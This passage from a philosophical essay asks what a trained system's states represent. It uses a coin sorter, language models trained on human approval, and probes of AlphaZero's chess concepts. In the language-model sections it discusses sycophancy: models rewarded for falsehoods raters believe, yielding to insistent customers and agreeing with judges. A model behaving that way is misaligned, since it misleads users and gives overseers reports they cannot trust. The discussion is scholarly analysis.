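A larger step size would speed this up, but it wouldn't make the sorter more like the cashier. The cashier changes what he does because he understands a sentence about coins and sees that it applies to him. Sellars held that obeying a rule involves two connected abilities: making the moves the rule covers, and using a language in which one can state the rule and assess those moves. Reinforcement can establish the moves before the learner can state anything, so this requirement doesn't bring back the regress.

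For Sellars, a word's meaning is its role in a system of pattern-governed behaviour. Akagi explains that some of these patterns lead into language, as when someone sees a red thing and says it is red. Others lead from one sentence to another, as in an inference, or out of language, as when a person acts on an intention. The sorter goes straight from the coin to the gate. Nothing in it corresponds to inferring from the Mint's withdrawal of a coin that the coin is no longer legal tender. Sellars's account is hard to apply to larger networks, partly because, as Gauker (2025) argues, Sellars doesn't clearly explain what these moves and transitions are. We therefore can't say whether a step between two layers of a network could count as an inference.

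The philosopher Robert Brandom (2018) places more emphasis on what speakers owe one another. For Brandom, making a claim means taking on a commitment, and other people can always ask whether the speaker is entitled to it. Understanding a claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it. Someone who calls a coin legal tender is committed, for example, to its legal consequences for creditors and debtors. She should also withdraw the claim when she learns that the Mint has withdrawn the coin. A parrot that had learned to squawk "legal tender" at round pounds would know none of this.

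The operator treats the sorter's acceptances as correct or incorrect, but the sorter, like the parrot, doesn't treat anything as correct or incorrect, including its own acceptances. It doesn't violate a commitment when the law changes, because it never made one. To make one by Brandom's standard, it would have to take part in the practice of giving and assessing reasons, and more rewards of the same kind wouldn't get it to do that.

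Brandom has to explain what makes a commitment binding, and explicit rules can't do this alone, because applying each rule correctly would require another rule. He holds instead that the most basic norms are implicit in practices, in which people treat each other's performances as correct or incorrect before anyone can formulate a rule. *Implicit Norms* (Salis, 2019) explains that this account has to avoid both the regress of rules and the reduction of norms to merely regular behaviour.

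In *Making it Implicit* (2003), Anandi Hattiangadi argues that Brandom doesn't escape this dilemma. If the operator treats an acceptance as wrong simply by being disposed to penalise it, then the norm is only a regularity in what she penalises, and her indulgence towards one forgery is part of it. If only correct penalties count, something else has to make them correct. Salis replies that Brandom can meet the challenge with a proper understanding of sanctions and of normative vocabulary, which on this reading expresses what is already implicit in practice. Salis would still have to explain what makes the operator's approval of the forgery a mistake. The practice of a wider group might do so, since banks and other shops would refuse the coin.

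### Finite training and correctness

*Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) sets out an argument that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein but did not fully endorse. Suppose you have never added any number as large as 57, and you answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum you have done fits both functions, but if you meant "quus", you should have answered 5.

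You could reply that you were disposed to answer 125 all along. Kripke objected that your dispositions are limited, since some numbers are so long that you would die before you could add them, and that you are also disposed to make mistakes. He also thought dispositions were the wrong kind of fact, because they concern what you would say, while meaning addition by "plus" concerns what you ought to say.

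This problem goes deeper than the fact that the sorter's rewards fit more than one rule. An engineer can find out which coins a trained sorter would accept by testing it or reading its parameters. She may find that it accepts 1% of worthless objects, but nothing in the parameters marks those acceptances as errors. Kripke similarly argued that whether any machine is malfunctioning depends on the program its designer had in mind, which the physical machine doesn't settle. The sorter's operator never had a set of parameters in mind, but she did have a standard. Her own training was finite too, though, so the sceptic can ask what makes it true that she means legal tender.

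A convention can require the kind of arbitrary change that makes "quus" seem perverse. Under the rules of legal tender, a coin sorter must accept round pounds until the middle of October 2017 and refuse them afterwards. Someone who knew only about the coins would naturally go on accepting any with the same weight and stamp, which would be wrong. Preferring the simplest rule that fits the rewards therefore does not help the sorter's engineers.

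Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about a person considered in isolation determines which of the two rules he is following. People say that someone is adding when his answers agree with theirs often enough, and they treat his departures as errors. This account is more attractive for money than for arithmetic, because the value of money depends on what other people do. Once everybody else refuses round pounds, the sorter no longer agrees with them. But agreement isn't enough to make a coin legal tender, because everyone could overlook a statute that had withdrawn it and be wrong.

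Some naturalists think that selection can supply a standard of correctness without a community. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke–Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), Millikan gives the example of a male hoverfly who, when chasing a passing female, turns by an amount that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. Males today have this mechanism because it helped earlier males catch females. A sceptic can invent a rule that agrees with every past chase but requires something different tomorrow. Millikan answers that only the ordinary rule explains how the earlier males succeeded and why the mechanism spread. A hoverfly that turns the wrong way fails to conform to that rule, even though it doesn't represent the rule and no other fly enforces it.

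David Papineau also explains content by selection, but without a special kind of "ought". Roughly, he argued in *Normativity and Judgement* (1999) that a naturalist can explain what makes a judgement true without mentioning norms, and that people have ordinary moral or practical reasons to want their judgements to be true. On this view, the sorter's state could be false in 2018 even if it made no sense to say that the sorter ought to have known better.

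Applied to the sorter, the naturalist reply depends on why the operator rewarded it as she did in 2016. If she kept up with the law, she rewarded it for accepting round pounds because they were legal tender, and she would have stopped if the Mint had withdrawn them a year earlier. Another operator might have memorised a list of good coins, never intending to update it, and rewarded the sorter because round pounds were on her list. The rewards and the parameters could be identical in both cases. But if the content of the "accept" state comes from whatever explains the rewards, then when a round pound triggers that state in 2018, the state is false in the first operator's sorter but not in the second's.

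Anyone who accepts that Swampman has no thoughts at first already agrees that physical duplicates can differ in content, so they have less reason to find it absurd that content depends on what an operator would have done in circumstances that never arose. A more serious worry for the naturalist is that the law affected the rewards only through the operator's verdicts, so the verdicts explain the rewards at least as well as the law does.

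### Functioning properly and getting things right

An engineer who inspects the sorter in 2018 will find nothing to repair, because its sensors are accurate and the network does what training shaped it to do. Yet it accepts a coin that isn't legal tender. In 1998 the American philosopher John Haugeland distinguished "functioning properly" as an information carrier from "getting things right", meaning objective correctness or truth. Mann and Pain (2022) quote this in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, alongside similar distinctions by other philosophers. Such distinctions underlie a common objection that theories deriving content from selection explain how a state can function properly but not how it can be true.

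Mann and Pain respond to a version of the objection by the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin. Hutto and Myin grant that selection can explain why an organism's states track things in its environment and why the tracking sometimes fails. They deny that this amounts to content, because a state with content must be capable of being true or false and must represent its object in a particular way, as someone can think of Venus either as the morning star or as the evening star. They conclude that the most basic minds have no content, and that minds with content depend on social practices. On their view, the sorter's state would be about neither legal tender nor weight and stamp.

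Mann and Pain agree that a theory of content must allow for truth and falsity, but argue that Millikan's theory does so. In her theory, the receiver's function determines what a signal is supposed to correspond to, as with the beaver's tail splash. When a honeybee dances, the watching workers' function is to reach food, so the dance is supposed to correspond to the food's location. A dance that sends them to an empty field is false, even if the dancer performed it perfectly. Sellars used the bee dance to show how behaviour can fit a pattern that the bee doesn't intend, while Millikan uses it to show how a signal can be true or false without anyone interpreting it.

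In the sorter, we can treat the sensors and network as the sender and the gate as the receiver. If the gate's function is to let in legal tender, the "accept" state is false when it opens the gate for a round pound in 2018, even though the sender works as well as before. Millikan's theory can therefore accommodate Haugeland's distinction. But if the gate's function is only to let in objects of a certain weight and stamp, the state is true. Evolution gave the receiver bees their function, but the gate has to get its function from the training, or from the operator's use of the machine, in which case the state's content would be at least partly derived.

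Mann and Pain concede that some other theories are more vulnerable to the objection, namely those that define content by adding a biological function to a correlation, as Neander does and Dretske arguably did. The sorter's state correlates best with weight and stamp, so on such a theory, its function would probably be to indicate those features. Withdrawing the round pound would then affect whether the state was useful, but not whether it was correct.

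Mann and Pain deny that a selection theory has to explain how something can represent an object in a particular way. They point out that Millikan has another solution to the puzzles about identity that usually motivate this demand. We don't have to settle this dispute to discuss the sorter, because the withdrawal of the round pound is enough to give the two readings of the sorter's state different truth conditions.

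### Norms as learned patterns

Leibo and colleagues propose a theory of appropriate behaviour that starts from predictive pattern completion rather than from rules or rewards. They model people as having something like a language model in their brains, and as acting by continuing a pattern in a likely way given what has come before. For example, a cashier holding a coin in effect works out what someone like him does in a situation like this.

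In their account, a sanction is any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, from a frown to a prison sentence. A behaviour is normative if people in general, including strangers, share a convention of sanctioning that encourages it or discourages its opposite. One operator's rewards therefore can't create a norm. Her approval of the forgery is a private quirk that doesn't change the general practice of punishing people for passing forged coins. The theory can therefore answer the problem that her penalties raised for Brandom, as long as the wider group doesn't share her mistake.

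A later paper, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), connects two types of norm to two ways of learning. People can put explicit norms, such as laws, into words, and they apply them by deliberately attending to them. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone, guide people who couldn't state them precisely, because experience has built them into long-term memory. This division resembles Sellars's distinction between obeying rules and pattern-governed behaviour. It also avoids the regress, since learning an implicit norm doesn't require anyone to state it.

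On this theory, a cashier who has handled round pounds for thirty years accepts them out of habit. After the withdrawal, he has to keep the new rule in mind until refusing them becomes habitual too, so he might take one absent-mindedly and then hand it back. The sorter's parameters correspond to the cashier's long-term memory, but it has nothing that could hold an announcement. A language model running a till could read the announcement in its instructions and start refusing round pounds at once, with no change to its parameters, though this leaves open what "legal tender" would then represent in the model.

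The 2024 paper discusses a similar contrast. A cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones, which probably belong to somebody. Researchers once expected such common-sense constraints to be very hard to express in a reward function. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model already encodes the fact that phones are more likely than wrappers to have an owner who wants them, and that one can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

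The theory explains less about how learners first acquire a convention, because it begins with adults who already have a culture. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves them with less to say about how cultures began and how children enter them. They also reject rational-choice theory's assumption that people act to maximise some quantity. Much of that theory treats a convention as one of several stable outcomes of a game. The modeller has to choose the game's payoffs in advance, and small changes in them can greatly alter the result. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people but maintain that pattern completion explains the effects more simply.

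This isn't obviously simpler, since the theory has to assume a large network already trained on a culture's language. A trainer who rewards an agent does supply a number from outside, so the objection to made-up payoffs doesn't apply to the sorter.

Under the theory, an explicit norm can also conflict with an implicit one. Suppose every shop in a town kept taking round pounds after their withdrawal, and customers scowled at anyone who refused them. The local norm would favour accepting the coins, although they were no longer legal tender. The operator would have to decide whether to reward the sorter for following the law or the local norm. Her choice would change what the sorter learned to do with round pounds, but not its two readings of each coin.

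## When a language model is trained on approval, what do its words stand for?

Unlike the coin sorter, a language model uses words, and it learns them from text in which people already use "legal tender" to mean legal tender. Suppose the operator uses a language model to answer customers' questions about coins. A customer describes a round £1 coin, and the model answers, "This coin is legal tender." English speakers will take this as a claim about the coin's legal status, and that claim is false. But the internal state that produced the sentence might be about legal tender, about what people write, or about what raters approve of.

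### Prediction, then approval

In pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a text that somebody wrote and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then makes the token that really came next more probable by reducing the quantity

loss = −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

If the text reads "This coin is legal tender" and the model gave "tender" a probability of 0.8, the loss for that word is 0.22. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The loss doesn't depend on whether the coin really is legal tender. If someone mistakenly wrote in 2018 that round pounds were still legal tender, training rewards the model for predicting the mistake.

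The second stage rewards answers that people prefer. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The pretrained model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them by written norms such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. A reward model learns to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a constraint that keeps it close to its pretrained behaviour.

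A common kind of reward model gives two answers, A and B, the scores r_A and r_B, and training fits the scores to the raters' choices by the formula

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose answer A says the round pound is legal tender and answer B says it no longer is. If 70% of raters prefer A because they never heard that the coin was withdrawn, the scores that best fit their choices will be higher for A, the false answer, by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The law can affect these scores only by affecting which answer raters prefer.

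### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but they seem to face the same problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière call it the vector grounding problem. It is the source question applied to language models, namely whether their vectors can be about things in the world without anyone interpreting them.

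A thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller suggests that a language model's words can't refer to things in the world. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the castaways may never notice. Even so, when the octopus sends the signal for "coconut", it doesn't seem to be referring to coconuts, because it has only connected that signal with other signals.

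Coelho Mollo and Millière reply with two conditions drawn from teleological theories of content. A state must carry information about something in the world, and selection or learning must have given it the function of doing so.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models meet the first condition because people who deal with the world wrote the training text. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, and they can still talk about it because they learned about it from others. The same goes for legal tender, since few people have read the statute that defines it. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model's dependence on human writers explains how its states came to be about things and doesn't show that they are about nothing. In a later post for the Brains Blog, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they concede that models differ substantially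 from people in this respect, because a model trained only on text depends on others for all its information and a person for only some of it.

The second condition is harder to meet by prediction alone. The immediate function of a pretrained model's states is to predict tokens, and a state can do that well or badly while being only about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that prediction can sometimes give states a further function. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising descriptions of it. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello. Its internal states came to match the position on the board, and when researchers altered one of these states, the model's predicted moves changed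 to fit the altered position.

But nothing determines what people write about coins in the way that the rules of Othello determine which moves can appear in a list of legal moves. Authors make mistakes, repeat old information and write fiction, so a state that tracked what an author believed would often predict the next word better than a state that tracked the truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that their argument from prediction probably works only in limited domains. So pretraining doesn't settle whether the state that produces "legal tender" in the sentence about the round pound is about the coin's status or about what a certain sort of writer would say.

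### From approval to truth

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the second stage. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Raters follow norms that include factual accuracy.
2. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world and not only on other text.
3. Training on the raters' preferences therefore preserves internal states that help to produce accurate answers, because of the information they carry about the world.
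4. Those states acquire the function of tracking the facts, and they misrepresent when they fail to do so.

If the argument works, the model's internal state behind "This coin is legal tender" is supposed to track legal tender, even if the model does so unreliably. When the model says this of the round pound, which is no longer legal tender, that state would then misrepresent the coin.

The third step is the doubtful one, because raters reward the answers they judge to be accurate. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that a language model's history of selection "borrows its world-connection from human raters". Cojocariu contrasts the model with a frog, which goes hungry if its fly detector responds to shadows, whatever anybody thinks of its performance. A model, however, earns the full reward when it gives raters a falsehood they believe.

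The uranium example shows that the model's reliance on other people for its connection to the world isn't a decisive objection. But the frog example raises a different problem. Testimony gives a learner information, while reward selects among the learner's states. Flies do both for the frog, since they trigger its detector and feed it when it responds correctly. The language model gets its information from other people's writing, but raters' opinions select among its states.

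How much this matters depends on how the raters judge answers. If they check every answer about coins against the Royal Mint's website, they approve answers because the answers are true, and training preserves a state that tracks legal tender because it tracks legal tender. If they rely on memories of 2016, a state that tracks those memories will get more reward. On questions where raters are usually right, rewards alone can't show which kind of state the model has, just as they couldn't show whether the sorter had learned about coins or about the operator.

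However, raters' opinions are also part of the world outside the text. A state whose function is to track approval would therefore meet both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, and it would be wrong whenever raters disliked an answer it had marked as one they would like. So they may well be right that feedback gives a model's states content without an interpreter, even if that content is about the raters. Their argument is stronger on where the content comes from than on what it is about.

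They suggest that the norm of helpfulness also connects a model to the world, because an answer helps only if the user succeeds at something. But a rater usually judges an answer by reading it, without seeing whether, for example, a customer manages to pay a debt with a round pound. The rewards therefore select for answers that look helpful, and these will often be helpful.

Pretraining may make the raters less important. Suppose it has produced one state that tracks the legal status of coins and another that tracks what a careless writer would say about them. If reward mainly selects among existing features, careful raters would strengthen the first state's influence without having to give it its content. The model would then have a better case for having representations of its own than the sorter, which started with only two sensor readings. But that case depends on the argument from pretraining,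 which is the weaker of the two arguments.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither a camera nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. If the operator has the language model direct a robot arm that sorts coins, but never trains the model on the results, the model's states acquire no new function. If she trains the whole system on whether each coin lands in the right tray, they do acquire one, though she still decides which tray is right.

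### Theories of content applied to ChatGPT

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, begin with the same worry. They write that developers train language models to predict text and then "to tell people what they want to hear", so there is no direct pressure to represent the truth. They argue that the models represent the world all the same. Their claim is about activations, the temporary internal states of a network as it processes a text, and they test it against five conditions from the philosophy of mind. To meet these conditions, the state behind "This coin is legal tender" would need the following features:

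- **Information:** it varies with whether the coin is legal tender.
- **Causal power:** changing it changes the answer.
- **Reasoning:** it combines with other states in the way a belief would, so that news of a withdrawal leads to the conclusion that the coin is no longer legal tender.
- **Structure:** its relations to the model's other states mirror relations among coins, dates and countries, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.
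- **Selection:** training preserved it for the job it does.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue from published experiments that language models have states of each kind, though not about coins. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that the models only shuffle words, but weaker evidence about what the states stand for. Coins that are legal tender and coins that well-informed people call legal tender are nearly always the same coins, so a state that carries information about one carries information about the other. Landau and Keren give another reason for caution, citing a 2026 proof that the number of chance correlations between a model's activations and a given property grows with the size of the model.

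Structure has a similar limitation. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that it can't by itself determine what a state refers to. In one experiment they describe, researchers gave the language model GPT-3 small grids of characters and asked for the direction of a marked square. After a few examples, the model could name directions it had not been shown, even when the researchers had rotated the grids so that the words no longer matched ordinary left and right. The model evidently had a stable arrangement of directions, but the same arrangement fitted both the normal and the rotated grids. Similarly, careful raters' opinions about coins have almost the same structure as the facts about coins, so structure does little to show whether a model's states represent the opinions or the facts.

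The selection condition may even favour the view that the model's states are about the raters' approval. Goldstein and Levinstein take the function of a network's weights to be their role in reducing the loss during training, and in the second stage success depends on approval. The reasoning condition is more useful here. A state about legal tender should change when the model receives news from the Mint, even if the customer hoped for a different answer, whereas a state about approval should vary with the customer's hopes.

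Goldstein and Levinstein think it remains open whether language models have beliefs and desires, which would also require stable dispositions to act.

### Reference through a community's practice

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) start from the system's outputs. They imagine that Lucie applies for a mortgage and a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. The bank refuses the loan, and Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank explains that its programmers trained the network on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those given by human assessors. With different data, the same program might have learned to judge people's political affiliation.

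Lucie therefore has a problem like the operator's. Her score could mean that she is a poor risk, or that a human assessor would have given her 550.

Cappelen and Dever defend externalism, the view that what a state or an output means depends partly on facts outside the system. They draw partly on Saul Kripke's account of names. Somebody attaches a name to a thing, and later speakers who pick up the name refer to the same thing, even if they know little about it and are wrong about some of it. Cappelen and Dever think existing externalist theories describe such connections in terms that fit only human beings. They propose a more abstract version, in which an AI system's history can also connect its terms to things.

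On a view of this kind, "legal tender" in the model's answer refers to legal tender because the model acquired the phrase from people who used it that way. The sentence is then false of the round pound, even if the raters liked the answer. Acquiring the phrase from other people doesn't make its meaning derived in the way the sorter's might be. A human cashier also got the phrase from other people, and his statements are about things without anyone having to interpret them.

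This is a plausible account of the words, but the internal state that produced them may stand for something else. A shop assistant on commission might tell every customer, "That coat suits you." The sentence is about the coat, and is sometimes false, even if he pays attention only to whether the customer is about to buy. Likewise, a model's answer could be about legal tender while the internal state that selected it was about approval. The label on the operator's "legal tender" lamp could also be wrong when the state inside the machine was right.

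Coelho Mollo and Millière connect the two more closely. They point out that a photocopy means what the author of the original meant, but a language model composes sentences that nobody has written before, so their meaning can't come from an author. They think it comes from the model's internal states. But a practice can give a new sentence meaning through its words, which would explain why the customer can understand the answer and act on it without any theory of the model's states.

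### Deferring to experts

In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that a community affects what its members think as well as what their words mean. In his example, a man who has had arthritis for years comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis occurs only in joints, and he accepts the correction. He had a false belief about arthritis. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and personal history, in a community where people also used "arthritis" for certain ailments outside the joints. There, the words "I have arthritis in my thigh" would have expressed a different belief, which might have been true.

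Suppose a cashier in 2018 thinks that a coin is legal tender if most shops accept it, and most shops near him still take round pounds. He looks at one and says, "This coin is legal tender." If Burge is right, the cashier has a false belief about legal tender rather than a true belief about what shops accept, even though he only ever checks what shops do. His exact duplicate would have been right in a community that used "legal tender" to mean whatever shops accept.

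If a thinker can have the concept of legal tender without being able to tell which coins fall under it, a language model's state might be about legal tender even though raters' opinions shaped what it responds to. But Burge took the patient's readiness to accept correction as a sign that he and his doctor meant the same thing by "arthritis", and it is unclear whether a model can defer to experts in this way.

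When a model withdraws its answer because a customer quotes the Royal Mint, it looks like deference, but training on approval could also teach a model to withdraw a correct answer because a customer is annoyed. The cashier should give way to the Mint but not to someone who is merely insistent. A model that made the same distinction across many subjects would have a much better claim to be deferring, as would one that looked up the coin on the Mint's website before answering. In that second case, it's unclear whether the content belongs to the model or to the larger system that includes the search tool, a question Coelho Mollo and Millière raise in their later post.

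The model may also give the next customer the old answer, because a correction in one conversation doesn't change its parameters. This seems less important, because a cashier with a very poor memory could still defer to the Mint every time somebody corrected him.

Butlin doesn't count a model trained only on prediction as an agent, so if deferring is an action, such a model can't defer. When an expert corrects a cashier in a dialogue, the model might continue with an apology because such dialogues often do, but if the cashier is stubborn, it would continue with a refusal. Rewarding whole answers may make deference possible, but when raters supply the reward, this training may also favour agreeing with whoever is judging.

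### Using a state as a representation

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that the main theories of content all presuppose representation instead of explaining how it arises. Wu distinguishes a statistical encoding, a state tuned to regularities in data, from a more demanding kind of representation. This second kind of state stands for something, and the system uses it according to what it stands for. It can also be wrong in a way that counts as failure within the system's own organisation, not only to an observer.

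Teleological theories explain what a state represents once some other part of the system uses it as a guide. Wu argues that they don't explain how a system first came to use its states this way, and that Dretske's learning period has the same gap, because the learner must already have a suitable organisation. The worry for Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is that raters might select mere statistical encodings, which would produce sentences the raters liked without anything in the model using the encodings to stand for coins.

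A defender of teleological theories can answer that they can describe the use without mentioning content. The sorter's gate opens when its internal state is high enough, and the later layers of a language model turn earlier states into words. If selection for such effects is enough to create content, the theory hasn't assumed any. Wu's requirement about failure is also very strict. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets may not meet it, although many people would say the frog has mistaken the pellets for flies.

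Wu suggests a more helpful way to find evidence, which is to look at cases where the meaning of a phrase and the usual patterns of words lead to different answers. The operator could tell the model that an imaginary country with English rules about debt has made brass buttons legal tender, and then ask whether a creditor there who refused full payment in buttons could still sue. People rarely write about buttons as legal tender, so familiar patterns of words would be a poor guide. Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models did worse when familiar associations were missing. Wu doesn't claim these failures prove that the models lack representation, and they are weak evidence about current models, which reason much better.

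If a model handled many such cases correctly, it would be hard to say that it was merely reproducing patterns of words. It could still have a state about approval, because competent raters would also approve of the right answer about buttons. Coelho Mollo and Millière's later post raises another possibility, that the contents of a model's states are partly or wholly "alien". The state behind "This coin is legal tender" might track a feature that was useful for prediction and reward but matches neither legal tender nor approval, and that people have no word for.

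## Can a reward set by others lead to concepts that no one supplied?

The chess program AlphaZero is a good place to look for features that people have no word for, because its trainers gave it so little. Engineers at DeepMind supplied the rules of chess and the ranking of a win above a draw, both human conventions, along with a way of encoding the board, a network and a search procedure. They gave it no human games and no advice on strategy. The coin sorter's operator judges every coin it accepts, but no person judged AlphaZero's moves, and the rules alone determined who had won.

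AlphaZero starts from random parameters and learns by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. A search uses both to explore possible continuations. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search explored most, and its predictions towards the actual results.

### Human concepts without human games

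In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network at many points during a million training steps. They defined a concept as a function that gives each position a number. A simple concept is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. A more complex one measures how freely the pieces can move. They took some concepts from the formulas of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and programmed 116 more.

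They then trained probes, which are small separate models that try to work out a concept's value from the network's activity. For a concept with a range of values, the probe computes

g(z) = w · z + b

where z lists the activations in one layer, and w and b are numbers fitted on 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty keeps most of the entries in w close to 0, so the probe can't do much calculation of its own. Fitting it leaves the network unchanged. The score on new positions, r², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

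For many concepts, the probes did badly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position from human concepts. Material, roughly the total worth of each side's pieces, already helped at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to the ones beginners learn, although no one had given AlphaZero any piece values.

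Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before he had seen these results. He thought that the version at 16,000 training steps evaluated material crudely, that the version at 32,000 evaluated it soundly, and that later versions mainly improved at judging attacks on the king. His assessment fits the probe results well, which makes it less likely that the probes picked up something irrelevant to how AlphaZero plays.

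### What a probe shows

The input already contains the whole position, so a layer can't add information about it, only make that information easier to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared probes fitted to the trained network with probes fitted to the raw input and to the untrained network. Where the probes on the trained network scored higher, training had made the concept easier to read.

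A concept that a probe can read from the network may still play no part in choosing a move. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in the longer preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, add that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that always accompanies it, and that no r² threshold shows that a concept is definitely present. Experiments that alter positions don't easily solve this, because changing one concept can change others. If a queen is shielding its king from a rook, for example, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

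Probes also depend on somebody's standard for the right answer. When McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off, they found 12 in which the estimate was more favourable to White than the score itself. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. They suggest that Stockfish's formula can leave out a half-finished exchange because its search will follow the exchange to the end, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for it. AlphaZero was never trained to match Stockfish, so the mismatch isn't evidence that AlphaZero made a mistake. It would be an error if the network's state represented Stockfish's score.

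*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) examines a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that plays chess at grandmaster level. Probes detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The paper describes the deeper representations as alien. They may be, but a low score could also mean that the network still has the human concept in a form the probes can't read.

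Other researchers have looked for abilities rather than single concepts. The probes of AlphaZero could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without the search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses concept representations to test whether agents plan, and reports evidence of planning in several agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and in one that plays a small version of Pac-Man. "Model-free" means that the agents' designers gave them no model of the game for trying out moves, so any planning had to develop through training.

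### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

A probe for a human concept can only find what people already have a name for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts without naming them first. They used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with inferior lines it had considered. They then looked for a vector v, a direction in the network's activity, such that

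v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity along the chosen line and z⁻ the activity along an inferior one. Among the vectors that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which favours simple directions. They reversed the inequality to find concepts that a good plan avoids.

This method produces many useless vectors, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

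- **Teachability:** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty:** They checked whether they could rebuild the vector more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

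The early versions learned much more from positions chosen for a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But training on the chosen positions also improved them more on random positions, so some of the benefit may have come from the chosen positions being more instructive in general.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its lines and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

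In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the king's position enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost. Chess players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, yet one grandmaster called ideas of this kind useful but "not natural".

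The experiment is too small to show much about any single concept. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts of gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3. They also acknowledge that the study phase may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero games would have helped to rule this out. The novelty filter also measures how AlphaZero's network represents human games, not what human players know.

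There is better evidence that AlphaZero uses these vectors. In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report that amplifying a concept vector inside the network changed the moves it chose. So AlphaZero probably has states that carry information about the position, affect its play and match no single idea that its trainers had.

### Two machines and a lamp

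AlphaZero's trainers fixed the rules of the game in advance, but learners can also establish a convention themselves. Suppose the operator splits the coin sorter into two machines. The first examines the coin but can't move the gate. The second controls the gate but sees only a lamp, which the first can turn blue or yellow, and nobody has decided what the colours mean. Both machines get a reward if the gate accepts a good coin or rejects a bad one, and nothing otherwise.

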